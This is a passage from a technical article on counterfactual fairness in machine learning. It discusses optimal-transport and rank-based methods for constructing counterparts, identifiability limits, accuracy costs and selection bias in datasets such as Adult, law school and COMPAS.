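where the average runs over the distribution of the noise. For the pair in the lending example, it is 0.24 × 0.11², or about 0.003. If the loss is cross-entropy, a common choice for classifiers, the cost is the conditional mutual information I(A; Y | U). This measures how much a person's group reveals about their outcome once their noise is known.

The averaged prediction is fair even if the original model is poor, because the calculation for the counterpart uses the same two terms in the opposite order. This requires the counterpart's own counterpart to be the original person. An exact, invertible transport map meets this requirement, so the method also achieves fairness relative to a chosen coupling. The flip test's two separately trained networks meet it only approximately, and random assignment of counterparts for discrete variables generally doesn't meet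 it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known counterfactuals, averaging over five runs. It had a lower error than two other perfectly fair methods, one of which predicts from the true noise alone. They take this as support for the theorem. But the best prediction from the noise alone is the same weighted average, because the noise is independent of the group. The advantage therefore probably comes from learning with limited data, since a model that is given a person's group has less unexplained variation during training.

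### When the counterparts are wrong

Suppose that estimated counterparts are never further than ε from the true ones, and that the model's prediction changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Zhou and colleagues prove that the averaged predictions for a person and their true counterfactual then differ by at most Lε on average. If only salaries are wrong, by at most 4, and each unit of salary changes predicted repayment by at most half a percentage point, the difference is at most 2 points. For squared error, the mistakes add at most

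p₀p₁ (L²ε² + 2Lε · average of |m₁ − m₀|)

to the accuracy cost.

The bound is reassuring about small mistakes, but ε is the distance to what would really have happened. If a transport map pairs people wrongly, more data can make the map more precise without reducing ε, and the mistake may not be detectable from the data, as in the earlier salary example.

Wrong counterparts can also fall where there is little training data. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest adding each person's estimated counterpart to the training data, with the original person's outcome. A real woman's hypothetical male counterpart, for example, gets her outcome, because a fair predictor has to predict the same for both. If the counterparts are correct, the best model trained this way is again the weighted average.

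In simulations, they added random errors to the counterparts. Larger errors tended to reduce both fairness and accuracy, but averaging remained better than the alternatives at every level of error. For a more realistic test, they trained a generative model on the law school data and simulated students from it, with sex as the sensitive attribute. They knew these students' counterfactuals but hid them from the methods. Averaging with the extra training data was both fairer and more accurate than the two alternatives. This is good evidence that the method tolerates estimation error, although the generative model defines which counterfactuals are correct.

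### The choice of baseline group

If fair adaptation uses one group as the baseline, that group's outcomes set the general level of everyone's predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen give the example of predicting whether people on parole will reoffend. A model predicts fewer reoffences with white people as the baseline than with Black people. Either choice gives the groups equal distributions of predictions.

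Their variant without a baseline works as follows:

1. Adapt all features and outcomes to group 0, and separately adapt them to group 1.
2. Combine each person's two sets of adapted features into one long record.
3. Train one model to predict the group 0 version of the outcome from this record, and another to predict the group 1 version.
4. Average the two predicted probabilities.

For continuous features, both adapted versions contain the same ranks. If quantile preservation holds and the models are accurate, the two probabilities are then the same ones that Zhou and colleagues combine. The only remaining difference is in the weights, since Plečko and Meinshausen weight the groups equally. In the lending example, the possible predictions for the woman and her counterpart are:

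| Rule | Predicted repayment for both |
|---|---|
| Men as baseline | 81.0% |
| Women as baseline | 70.0% |
| Equal weights | 75.5% |
| Weights equal to group shares | 76.6% |

A lender with a threshold of 76% would approve both applicants under the first and last rules and reject both under the other two. Weighting by group shares keeps the average prediction equal to the population's average outcome, but it gives a small minority little influence. If women were 10% of applicants, the prediction would be 79.9%, close to the men's rate.

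The general level of the scores matters less when the number of favourable decisions is fixed. A university with 500 places admits 500 people whatever the average score is, so the choice of baseline affects only how applicants are ranked. If parole depends on a fixed threshold, the baseline can affect how many people stay in prison. Plečko and Meinshausen call the choice somewhat arbitrary, and requiring equality between groups doesn't narrow it, because every rule in the table achieves that.

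With discrete features, the variant also assigns counterparts randomly in both groups. In the earlier degree example, members of group 1 without a degree can still gain one in the group 0 version of their record, but members of group 0 with a degree now also have a 1/5 chance of losing it in the group 1 version.

### Transporting scores instead of features

All of these methods need a counterpart's features at some stage. Score transport needs only the scores that a model has already produced, so a developer can apply it to someone else's model. Chiappa, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *A General Approach to Fairness with Optimal Transport*, move each group's scores to a common distribution with as little change as possible. If r is a person's rank among the scores of their own group, and Q₀ and Q₁ are the quantile functions of the two groups' scores, the new score is

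p₀Q₀(r) + p₁Q₁(r).

The common distribution, called a Wasserstein barycentre, has the lowest average squared transport cost from the groups, weighted by group size. For classification, Chiappa and colleagues recommend replacing squared distance with absolute distance, which minimises the expected number of changed decisions. A developer can also move the scores only part of the way, which preserves more accuracy but achieves less parity.

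Ranks are uniform in both groups, so the new scores have the same distribution in each, and parity holds at every decision threshold. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) proves that this is the most accurate predictor with demographic parity under squared error, if the original scores are the best possible predictions and have densities. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) extends the approach to other losses, but requires the score to contain all the information in the features and group about the outcome's distribution, which is more than an ordinary regression needs.

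Score transport pairs a woman with the man who has the same score rank, even if his education or experience is very different. In an example with two women and two men in groups of equal size, the first woman has a technical skill that raises men's scores but not women's, so her causal counterpart scores much higher than she does.

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 40 | 60 |
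| Score of causal counterpart | 80 | 50 |
| Score of man with same score rank | 50 | 80 |
| Average with causal counterpart | 60 | 55 |
| After score transport | 45 | 70 |

Both methods give the two groups identical scores, but they rank the women in opposite orders. Score transport keeps the model's ranking within each group, so if that ranking is distorted for women, as it is here, the distortion remains.

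### Transporting scores within levels of ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) combine score transport with some causal knowledge. They assume that a person's features and group reveal an underlying ability that is independent of the group. They rank a woman's score only among women of the same ability, then average the scores that women and men of that ability have at that rank. If everyone were treated as having the same ability, this would be ordinary score transport.

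They prove that equal score distributions at each level of ability are equivalent to counterfactual fairness, but they define the counterfactual differently from Kusner and colleagues. In their version, a student's ability stays fixed while other influences, such as a noisy neighbour during homework, are redrawn. The predictor therefore needn't give a student the same score as her counterpart with the same luck.

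Since few people have exactly the same ability, the method divides ability into intervals. These must be narrow enough to group people of similar ability but wide enough to contain enough people. With the best number of intervals, bounds on both the remaining unfairness and the loss of accuracy shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people used for the correction. Halving these bounds therefore takes about eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method that is almost fair can guarantee that the loss of accuracy shrinks faster.

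The rate at which the bound shrinks as the number of people grows is more useful than the bound's value. With two groups, and with the constant that limits how fast score distributions change with ability set to 1, the bound on unfairness for a million people is still larger than the maximum possible unfairness. The analysis also assumes the formula for ability is known, so it ignores any error in estimating ability.

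The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Needed for a new person | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | features and group | closer predictions for matched people as λ grows |
| Averaged predictions | features, group, counterpart and group shares | same prediction for a person and counterpart, if the map is exactly invertible |
| Two-world averaging | both adapted records | same prediction for a person and counterpart, if features are continuous |
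| Score transport | score, group and both score distributions | same distribution of predictions in both groups |
| Score transport within ability levels | the same, plus ability | same distribution at each level of ability |

### The accuracy cost

Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness each increase mean squared error by p₀p₁ times the average squared difference between matched scores, as Zhou and colleagues derived for counterfactual fairness. Score transport, which gives parity, matches people by score rank instead of by noise, and rank matching minimizes this average. Under the assumptions of Zhou and colleagues, parity therefore never increases the error more than counterfactual fairness does, and the increases are equal only if counterparts have the same score rank. With the two women above, the increase is 62.5 for parity and 212.5 for counterfactual fairness.

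The loss of accuracy varies greatly between datasets. Chiappa and colleagues applied full score transport to linear predictions for three numerical outcomes. They defined four groups by age and sex in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, eight by race in Communities and Crime, and four by race and sex in law school data. The gap in the table is an average over all pairs of groups. For each pair, it uses the largest difference, at any score, between the two groups' shares of people below that score.

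| Data | Mean squared error before | After | Gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Youth | 1.210 | 1.374 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.020 | 0.063 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Law school | 0.059 | 0.211 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The squared error rose by 14% in the first dataset and more than tripled in the other two. The fair law school models of Kusner and colleagues raised it by only about 11% or 13%. But their full model had a squared error of 0.76, compared with 0.059 here, so the task setup must differ between the two studies. A developer can't assume that an increase in error measured in one study will apply elsewhere. Part of any increase may also arise because the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination that the fair model doesn't reproduce.

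Chiappa and colleagues also used transport to correct estimated noise on the Adult data. They treated the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through education as unfair. A plain correction raised the classification error from 18.3% to 19.5%. Adding a transport penalty raised the error to 20.6% but reduced the gap between men's and women's noise distributions from 0.97 to 0.46, though the estimated noise still depended heavily on sex.

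When a method predicts a range of outcomes, treating counterparts alike can widen that range. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to construct a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) makes these sets the same for a person and their counterpart. For each possible outcome, the method measures how badly it fits each of their two records, then combines the two numbers, for instance by averaging. It calibrates the cutoff for including an outcome in the set on these combined numbers.

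This doesn't require retraining or knowing the groups' shares. In experiments on simulated and real data, it greatly reduced unfairness while making the sets only modestly larger. Merging the separate sets for a person and their counterpart would also be fair, but the merged sets would be larger than necessary. Wrong counterparts can make the sets unfair, but they don't affect the 90% guarantee, which holds for any fixed measure of fit as long as new people resemble those used for calibration.

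## When a transported counterpart is the causal counterfactual

Zhou and colleagues bound the damage from wrong counterparts in terms of the distance between a person's counterpart and their true counterfactual. To keep this distance small, the transported women as a group must have the distribution that these same women would have had as men, and each woman must arrive at her own place in that distribution.

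### What observed data can settle

Let U stand for all the noise behind the features, and let fₐ be the function that turns this noise into features in group a. A woman has features f₁(U), and as a man she would have had f₀(U). If the sensitive attribute is a root node and shares no hidden cause with the features, U has the same distribution among women as among men. The features that women would have had as men then have the same distribution as the features of actual men, which we can estimate from data. As De Lara and colleagues point out, we therefore don't need the causal model to find this distribution, but we still need it to decide which woman corresponds to which man.

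Without the assumption, even the distribution can be wrong. Suppose region of birth affects both religion and income, while religion has no effect on income. People from the north earn 50 on average and people from the south earn 30. One religion has 80% of its members from the north, and the other has 20%. Changing a person's religion would not change their income, but transporting the first group to the second lowers its average income from 46 to 34.

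Whether race or sex meets the assumption is disputed. Suppose for now that it does, so that only the matching of individuals remains open.

### When optimal transport recovers the counterfactual

De Lara and colleagues prove that optimal transport with squared distance gives every person their causal counterfactual under four conditions:

1. The causal graph has no loops, and the sensitive attribute is a root node that shares no hidden cause with the features.
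2. Within each group, a person's features determine their noise exactly, so each fₐ has an inverse.
3. The features have a density and finite variances in each group.
4. The map from actual to counterfactual features is the gradient of a convex function.

The proof begins with the second condition. A woman with features x has noise f₁⁻¹(x), so as a man she would have had the features

T*(x) = f₀(f₁⁻¹(x)).

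By the first condition, T* carries the women's distribution to the men's, so it is one of the many transport maps between the two groups. The remaining step is to show that it is the optimal one.

For any pair,

‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′.

The first two terms have the same average under every coupling, so minimising the average squared distance means maximising the average of x·x′. By the fourth condition, T* is the gradient of some convex function φ. Let φ*(x′) be the largest value that x·x′ − φ(x) takes over all x. Then

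x·x′ ≤ φ(x) + φ*(x′)

for every pair, and wherever φ has a gradient, the two sides are equal only if x′ = T*(x). The right-hand side has the same average under every coupling. Pairing each x with T*(x) therefore gives the highest possible average of x·x′, and no other coupling reaches it. (De Lara and colleagues cite theorems by Yann Brenier and Robert McCann for this last part.)

The result depends mostly on the fourth condition. With a single feature, the gradient of a convex function is an increasing function, so the condition amounts to quantile preservation. With several features, it is hard to say which causal models satisfy the condition, and De Lara and colleagues do not have a full description of them.

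They do show that linear additive models qualify. In these models, each feature is a weighted sum of its causes plus a constant and a noise term:

X = MX + wA + b + U.

Solving for X gives X = (I − M)⁻¹(wA + b + U), where I is the identity matrix. Changing A from a to a′ while keeping U fixed therefore adds the same vector to everybody's features:

T*(x) = x + v, with v = (I − M)⁻¹w(a′ − a).

The shift x + v is the gradient of the convex function ½‖x‖² + v·x, so the theorem applies. In the lending example, v is (2, 8), which turns the woman's record of (13, 38) into (15, 46), so joint optimal transport agrees with fair adaptation. The choice of units changed Bob's counterpart, but it makes no difference here because a shift remains a shift after rescaling. An analyst who knew that the model was linear could skip the transport and find v by subtracting the group means.

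Data can refute such a model. A shift changes only the means, so the spreads and correlations of the features must be the same in both groups. For example, salaries with a standard deviation of 5 among women and 10 among men would rule the model out. Equal spreads and correlations do not confirm it, though, because a model with different counterfactuals can produce the same two distributions.

### A counterexample and the general limit

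De Lara and colleagues also give a simple model that the theorem does not cover:

X₁ = U₁, X₂ = A·X₁² + U₂.

Take a person in group 0 with features (2, 1). Their noise is also (2, 1), so in group 1 they would have had X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 4 + 1 = 5. In general, the causal map is

T*(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²).

In a gradient, the first component changes with x₂ at the same rate as the second changes with x₁. Here the first rate is 0 and the second is 2x₁, so this is not a gradient.

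A second person is at (1, 2) and would have been at (1, 3) in group 1. The squared distances from the two people to their causal counterfactuals are 16 and 1, a total of 17. If the two people swap counterparts, the squared distances are 5 and 10, a total of 15. Optimal transport minimizes this total, so it would produce the swap and give both people the wrong counterfactual.

De Lara and Ganassali (2025) prove in *What is a good matching of probability measures?* that, in a causal model without loops and with one independent noise term per feature, optimal transport gives the causal counterfactual only if each feature's new value is an increasing function of its own old value alone. For smooth maps, the dependence on a single feature follows from the matrix of the map's derivatives. Without loops, a feature's new value can depend only on the old values of that feature and the ones before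 it in causal order, so the matrix is triangular. The optimal transport map is a gradient, so the matrix is also symmetric. A matrix that is both triangular and symmetric is diagonal, which means that each feature's new value depends only on its own old value.

This excludes many ordinary forms of discrimination. In the hiring example, men but not women get credit in the interview for a good test result, so the interview score a woman would have received as a man depends on both her test score and her actual interview score. Optimal transport can't give exactly the right counterfactual in this example, whatever units are chosen for the scores.

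Optimal transport has another problem when there are three or more groups. With causal counterfactuals, moving a person from group 1 to group 2 and then to group 3 gives the same result as moving them directly to group 3. Optimal transport maps often lack this consistency, and when they lack it, they are not the counterfactuals of any structural causal model.

### Rereading the law school comparison

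De Lara and colleagues mapped Black law students to white counterparts in two ways. They used the linear causal model mentioned earlier, which moves every student by the same amount, and an optimal transport map estimated from 800 students of each race. In plots of 200 students per group, the two methods appeared to move students in the densest part of the data by nearly the same amount. They disagreed near the edges, where the transport map was estimated from few students. The theorem explains why the methods mostly agreed, so their agreement is weaker evidence for transport than it might seem.

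If both score distributions have roughly the same shape in the two groups, the optimal map must be close to a shift. The linear model is a shift by construction, and both methods have to reproduce the difference in means. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the shapes are similar. It provides little evidence about how transport performs when race changes the relationship between two features, and it does not test the linear model's own counterfactuals, which nobody observed. The same is true of the similar numbers of flips that Black and colleagues found on these data.

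Simulated data would make a harder test, since the researcher can choose a model like the counterexample above and knows every person's true counterfactual.

### The route through ranks

Fair adaptation and sequential transport avoid the counterexample by using the causal graph. They recover the counterfactual if the graph is correct, the noise terms are independent, and each variable increases with its own noise.

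To see why, take a variable V = g(pa(V), U), where pa(V) stands for its direct causes and U for its noise. Because V increases with U, a woman's rank on V among women with the same values of the causes equals the rank of her noise. If she had been a man, her noise would have been the same, and its distribution does not depend on the causes. She would therefore have had the same rank among men whose causes have the values hers would have had. Both methods construct her counterpart by keeping her rank in this way. The argument also works if V decreases with U, as long as it does so in both groups and for all values of the causes.

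In the counterexample, X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so the person's X₁ stays at 2. Among people with X₁ = 2, X₂ is U₂ in group 0 and 4 + U₂ in group 1. The person with X₂ = 1 therefore moves to 5, which matches the causal counterfactual.

De Lara and Ganassali prove that, for a given graph without loops and any continuous group distributions compatible with it, some causal model has the same counterfactuals as sequential transport. This is an advantage over optimal transport, whose maps may not match any causal model. But the model that matches sequential transport need not be the one that generated the salaries. The same limitation applies to the result that Silva criticised in the argument over demographic parity.

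De Lara and Ganassali also examine a way to keep ranks on all features at once. It transports both groups to a common reference distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a cube, and pairs the people who arrive at the same point. The results are consistent across three or more groups. In linear additive models the method also gives the right counterfactual, because the two groups differ only by a shift. They leave open which other causal models it fits, but they analyse smooth models in which each coordinate of the reference distribution corresponds to the noise of one feature. In these models, the method maps noise to features correctly only if no feature affects another or if every influence runs in both directions. An analyst who reads the coordinates this way may therefore contradict their own causal graph.

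### Two models that no experiment can separate

The assumption that noise acts in the same direction in both groups is not one that data can check. Return to the salaries, which have mean 40 and standard deviation 5 among women, and mean 50 and standard deviation 10 among men. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of sex, and let Q₁ and Q₀ be the quantile functions of women's and men's salaries. Consider two models:

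- Women earn Q₁(U) and men earn Q₀(U).
- Women earn Q₁(U) and men earn Q₀(1 − U).

If U is uniform, so is 1 − U. Both models therefore produce the same distribution of salaries for women, and likewise for men. An experiment that assigned sex at random would not distinguish the models, because it would still show each person in only one group.

A woman at the 90th percentile earns about 46.4, and in both models her noise is 0.9. As a man, she would have earned 62.8 (the 90th percentile of men) under the first model and 37.2 (the 10th percentile) under the second. The two models correspond to ρ = 1 and ρ = −1 in the earlier salary example, and every correlation in between fits the data equally well.

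Researchers have looked for conditions that rule out the second model, so that the data identify, or determine, the counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023), by Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, considers models in which each variable corresponds one-to-one with its noise once its causes are fixed. This condition is not enough, since both salary models satisfy it. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) shows that counterfactuals are identified exactly when all models that fit the data recover the same noise, up to a relabelling that does not depend on the variable's causes. The second salary model relabels the first model's U as 1 − U for men only, so the relabelling depends on sex and the counterfactuals are not identified.

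Continuity greatly narrows the possibilities. If a variable is a continuous one-to-one function of a single noise term, it must either always increase or always decrease with that noise. If it also changes continuously with education, the direction cannot switch between education levels. But sex takes only the values 0 and 1, so the direction could still switch between women and men. In the lending example, it may or may not switch for education, and likewise for salary, so the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 has four possible counterparts.

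| | Salary rank kept | Salary rank reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Education rank kept | (15, 46) | (15, 42) |
| Education rank reversed | (13, 42) | (13, 38) |

All four models generate the same records for women and men. In the last one, she would have had exactly the record she has now.

When a variable has several dimensions, "increasing in the noise" has no single meaning. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) seeks conditions on the transport map that identify counterfactuals in this case. The paper also likens rank preservation to an assumption in epidemiology that excludes "defiers", people whose disease risk would fall if exposed to a risk factor. This is a strong assumption. In the earlier degree example, it implies that everyone who has a degree in the group with the lower rate would also have one in the other group.

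### Should we assume that people keep their ranks?

Plečko and Meinshausen accept that quantile preservation cannot be tested, even in principle, and defend it with arguments that vary widely in strength. One is that matching ranks moves people the least. This is a true property of the map, but a change of sex need not have had the smallest possible effect on someone's life.

They also consider two normal distributions that differ only in their means. Rank matching shifts everyone by the difference in means, so the shift goes to zero as the means converge. Rank reversal would still move a woman from 10 above the average to 10 below it, even when the two groups have identical distributions. Reversal looks absurd if we believe that group membership affects nobody when the distributions are identical. But that belief is a claim about counterfactuals, and it is false in the model where X is U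 in one group and −U in the other.

The argument from upbringing, genes and other unrecorded influences is the best of them, but a trait may stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose managers reward assertiveness in men and punish it in women. An assertive woman then has a low salary for a woman with her education, but if she had been a man with the same personality, her salary would have been high for a man. The discrimination itself makes quantile preservation fail here. The assumption is safer for variables that respond to a trait in the same way in both groups, such as the score on a machine-marked test.

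A more radical objection is that counterfactual reasoning is unscientific because nothing can falsify it. De Lara and Ganassali attribute this view to the statistician Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 for causal inference without counterfactuals. They reply that people still need counterfactuals to define fairness, harm and credit. This explains why people keep using counterfactuals, but it gives no way to choose between the two salary models. Someone who agrees with Dawid can still accept the group guarantee of fair adaptation, but not the claim that a particular woman's adapted record is the one she would have had.

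A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. *Nonparametric Point Identification of Treatment Effect Distributions via Rank Stickiness* (2026) asks only that people tend to keep their order on average. Draw two people at random, and let Y₀, Y₁ and Y₀′, Y₁′ be their outcomes in the two groups. A coupling π satisfies average rank preservation if

R(π) = ½ · average of (Y₀ − Y₀′)·(Y₁ − Y₁′) > 0.

With one outcome variable, R(π) is the covariance between a person's two potential outcomes, so the condition only requires their correlation to be positive. If the two are also jointly normal, the expected salary as a man for the woman who earns 45 could be anything above 50 and up to 60.

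A stricter version requires R(π) to exceed ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the independent coupling, which measures how far the matching is from random. The coupling that maximises the difference between these two quantities solves the optimal transport problem with an entropy penalty. In the salary example, ε = 75 gives a correlation of 0.5 and an expected salary of 55, while ε = 10.6 gives a correlation of 0.9 and an expected salary of 59. The two salary distributions are the same in both cases, so the analyst still has to justify the choice of ε on other grounds.

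### Bounds instead of a single counterpart

Without any assumption about ranks, data can still limit some averages. For the two salaries of a woman, one as a woman and one as a man, let F₁ and F₀ be the distribution functions. The probability that the first is at most x and the second at most y must lie between

max(F₁(x) + F₀(y) − 1, 0) and min(F₁(x), F₀(y)).

Rank matching reaches the upper limit for every x and y, and rank reversal reaches the lower limit. The average squared difference between the two salaries is 225 − 100ρ, so it lies between 125 and 325.

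Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2025), in *Conservative inference for counterfactuals*, show that although the joint distribution of a person's counterfactual outcomes is not identified, the version with the smallest treatment effect is. Their 2023 preprint describes this version as giving each person the flattest curve of outcomes, across all values of the treatment, that is consistent with the data. *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains that the smallest effect is a lower bound on the true effect because the true joint distribution is one of those compatible with the data.

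Rank matching is therefore useful even if ranks don't persist. It gives an auditor a lower bound on the mean squared difference between women's actual and counterfactual salaries. However, the bound can be uninformative about a classifier. If the classifier's scores have the same distribution in both groups, the bound is zero, however badly it treats individuals. Based on the two distributions alone, any one woman's counterfactual salary could be any salary that men earn.

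Fernandes Machado and colleagues describe their sequential transport as choosing one interpretable counterfactual from the set of compatible ones. That description is fair as long as readers of an audit also learn how large the set is.

Features that the sensitive attribute does not influence can narrow this range. *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies bounds obtained by matching people only within levels of such features. Suppose that age has the same distribution in both groups, salary rises linearly with age, and age accounts for half of the variance in salary in each group. Even if ranks reverse completely among people of the same age, the overall correlation is 0 instead of −1. The average squared difference therefore lies between 125 and 225, a range half as wide as before.

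### Hidden causes shared by the features

Fair adaptation and sequential transport also assume that the features share no hidden causes with each other. The optimal transport theorem allows such causes, as long as the features share no hidden causes with the sensitive attribute. This difference matters when a developer treats a mediator as a resolving variable.

Suppose that in the lending example, parents' wealth raises both education and salary but was not recorded. Each extra year of education still goes with 2 more in salary, but education causes only 1 of this, and the other 1 reflects parents' wealth. The observed data are unchanged, so the two groups differ by the same shift as before and the woman's full counterpart is still (15, 46).

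If education is resolving, however, fair adaptation compares her with men who also have 13 years of education and raises her salary from 38 to 42. Those men are a year below the male average, while she is a year above the female average, so their parents tend to be poorer than hers. If she were a man with the same education and parents, she would have earned 44. Fair adaptation therefore estimates the direct effect of sex as 4, when it is actually 6.

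Fernandes Machado and colleagues accordingly exclude hidden causes of this kind before they give a causal meaning to their direct and indirect parts.

Alternatively, one can ask how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. If parents' wealth accounts for k of the 2 points per year of education, the woman's corrected salary is 42 + 2k. A lender who is confident that k is between 0 and 1 can report a range of 42 to 44 and check whether the decision changes within it.

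Kilbertus and colleagues develop this idea for counterfactual fairness in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). Their method finds the worst-case change in a predictor's counterfactual fairness for a chosen amount of confounding. They give a fast procedure for confounding between two variables. For more variables, they search for the worst case using gradients computed by automatic differentiation. Even under strong confounding, predictors trained to be counterfactually fair lost less fairness than predictors using all features or all except the sensitive attribute.

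This is encouraging for developers who doubt that they have measured everything relevant. But the analysis computes counterfactuals by giving each person the same noise in both groups, so it does not cover cases where the same trait helps men and harms women.

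## Treating race or sex as a cause with no causes of its own

The guarantees of the transport methods mostly assume that the sensitive attribute is a root node, meaning that no measured variable causes it. They also assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the attribute and the features, and that the way people entered the dataset has not linked the attribute to anything else. Without these assumptions, the men in a dataset may not be distributed as the women in it would have been if they were men.

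For sex, the two claims about causes are plausible in a whole population. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, treat sex at birth as close to random, so that a country's population resembles a large randomised trial, but they reject that assumption for race. A child's race at birth is correlated with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood, which affect almost everything measured later. Kusner and colleagues suggested counting the parents' race as sensitive too, but this has the same problem because the parents' race is correlated with the same conditions one generation earlier.

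A transport map from Black to white applicants therefore also removes differences in family wealth. Whether it should do so depends on whether we count historical disadvantage as part of race, and we can't determine that from the data.

### Adult and the people missing from it

Women in the Adult income data differ from men in age and race, although the graph that Plečko and Meinshausen used has no link between sex and age, race or nationality. They attribute these differences to how the data were sampled.

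Sampling can create such a link because Adult leaves out people who worked no hours. Suppose a population has two equally large age groups, each half women and half men. Suppose also that 70% of young women and 80% of young men have paid work, compared with 60% of old women and 90% of old men. Young people then make up 54% of working women but 47% of working men, although sex and age are unrelated in the population.

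Fair adaptation leaves age unchanged, so the adapted women would still be younger than the men on average, and a model that uses age could still give the groups different predictions. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore cut the data down to 26,052 white people with matching ages.

The restriction discarded 22,790 records, including those of everyone who isn't white. The results therefore provide no evidence about how well the method works for Black women. The remaining men have the women's age distribution, so the reported accuracy and parity gap don't describe the original workforce either.

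A developer could keep every record by accepting a weaker guarantee. Fair adaptation already compares people who match on causes such as age and race. If the rest of the graph is right, predictions will have the same distribution among women and men of the same age, race and nationality, though not among women and men overall.

Resampling also can't add people who never entered the data. Women were 50.9% of the US population in 1994 but only 33% of the people in Adult. Some of the men in Adult would probably have had no paid work as women. Removing men at random does not single them out, and every man who remains still gets a counterpart with a job.

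### How selection changes the counterfactual

Fawkes and colleagues' main example is the law school data, which contain only people who reached law school. Suppose a population has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and that sex affects who applies but not anyone's entrance exam score.

| | High scorers who apply | Low scorers who apply |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Women | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 |

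Among the applicants, 75% of women and 50% of men have high scores. Each woman would have had the same score if she had been a man. But a transport map from women to men must reproduce the men's distribution, so it turns 100 of the 300 high-scoring women into low scorers. In effect, the map penalises women for applying when other women were put off.

Fawkes and colleagues give a similar example in which a disability halves the time a student can study. A student who reaches the application stage despite the disability is probably exceptional, but the usual counterfactual makes them look like an average applicant without it.

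To make the argument precise, let S = 1 mean that a person is in the dataset, and let S(a) be the value S would take if they belonged to group a. Fawkes and colleagues assume that sex meets the root-node assumption in the whole population and that all noise terms there are independent. They prove that a model of this kind can give the right counterfactuals for the dataset if and only if

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

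for all groups a and a′ and all features x that occur in group a. For a high-scoring woman in the example, the left side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the right side is 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the condition fails. It holds if the dataset covers the whole population or is a random sample of it. Otherwise the effects of sex and the features on selection have to cancel exactly, and nothing suggests that they do so among law school applicants.

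An auditor can sometimes show that the condition fails without knowing any counterfactuals. In the example, a high-scoring woman's chance of applying as a man would have to be 0.6 × 0.8/0.4 = 1.2, which is impossible. The same reasoning shows that the condition fails for the Adult dataset. Women entered it at 0.475 times the rate of men. Any woman in the census records who met its rules, such as working at least some hours and earning over $100, was certain to enter, so her chance of entering as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1.

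This proves that no model of the usual kind gets the counterfactuals for Adult exactly right, but it doesn't show how wrong such models are. For someone who would have had a job either way, the error may be small. The path-specific analyses of Adult described earlier also can't rely on the theorems that would let them identify effects. For the law school data, the test would require some group of women whose chance of entering was above 0.789. (The paper's summary table gives 0.753, but the underlying figures give 0.789.) Fawkes and colleagues don't identify such a group, and they warn that passing the test is not evidence that the assumption holds.

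A predictor that is fair according to a model of this kind still satisfies demographic parity in the dataset, but if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, it may achieve nothing more. In the example, a university that admits all high scorers is counterfactually fair because it would make the same decision about each applicant if their sex were different, even though it admits 75% of women and 50% of men. Forcing the rates to be equal would make admissions unfair.

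Two other possible causal readings of the transported counterpart have problems. The first describes the person as a member of the other group who had also entered the dataset, but nobody can tell who would have entered it whichever group they belonged to. The second describes a change of sex at the moment of application. Grades and exam scores already exist by then and shouldn't change, so there is nothing to transport.

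The COMPAS data raise the same problem, because they contain only people who came into contact with the criminal justice system. If police arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, some Black defendants would not be in the data had they been white. Plečko and Meinshausen concede that readers may reject the causal structure they assume for COMPAS. Fernandes Machado and colleagues use a simplified graph for the same data that has an arrow from race to age. Nobody would be older or younger if their race were different, so this arrow makes sense only as a description of who is in the data.

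### Whether race or sex can change on its own

Some philosophers and social scientists would object to these counterfactuals even if the data covered everybody. Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley admissions example, the arrow from sex to department choice implies that sex is separate from the pattern of who applies where, and would keep its meaning if that pattern disappeared.

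Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, reject this implication and compare sex with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and accepting the Pope's authority are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of being Catholic. They call such relations constitutive. Yet in a modular model, all Catholics could start attending synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means or its other effects. They argue that sex, as a social status, similarly consists partly of expectations, such as the expectation that mathematics is for men.

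To show that sex is more than a bodily trait, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be a different kind of wrong. On this view, we object to sex discrimination in particular because of the patterns that a causal graph lists as separate effects of sex.

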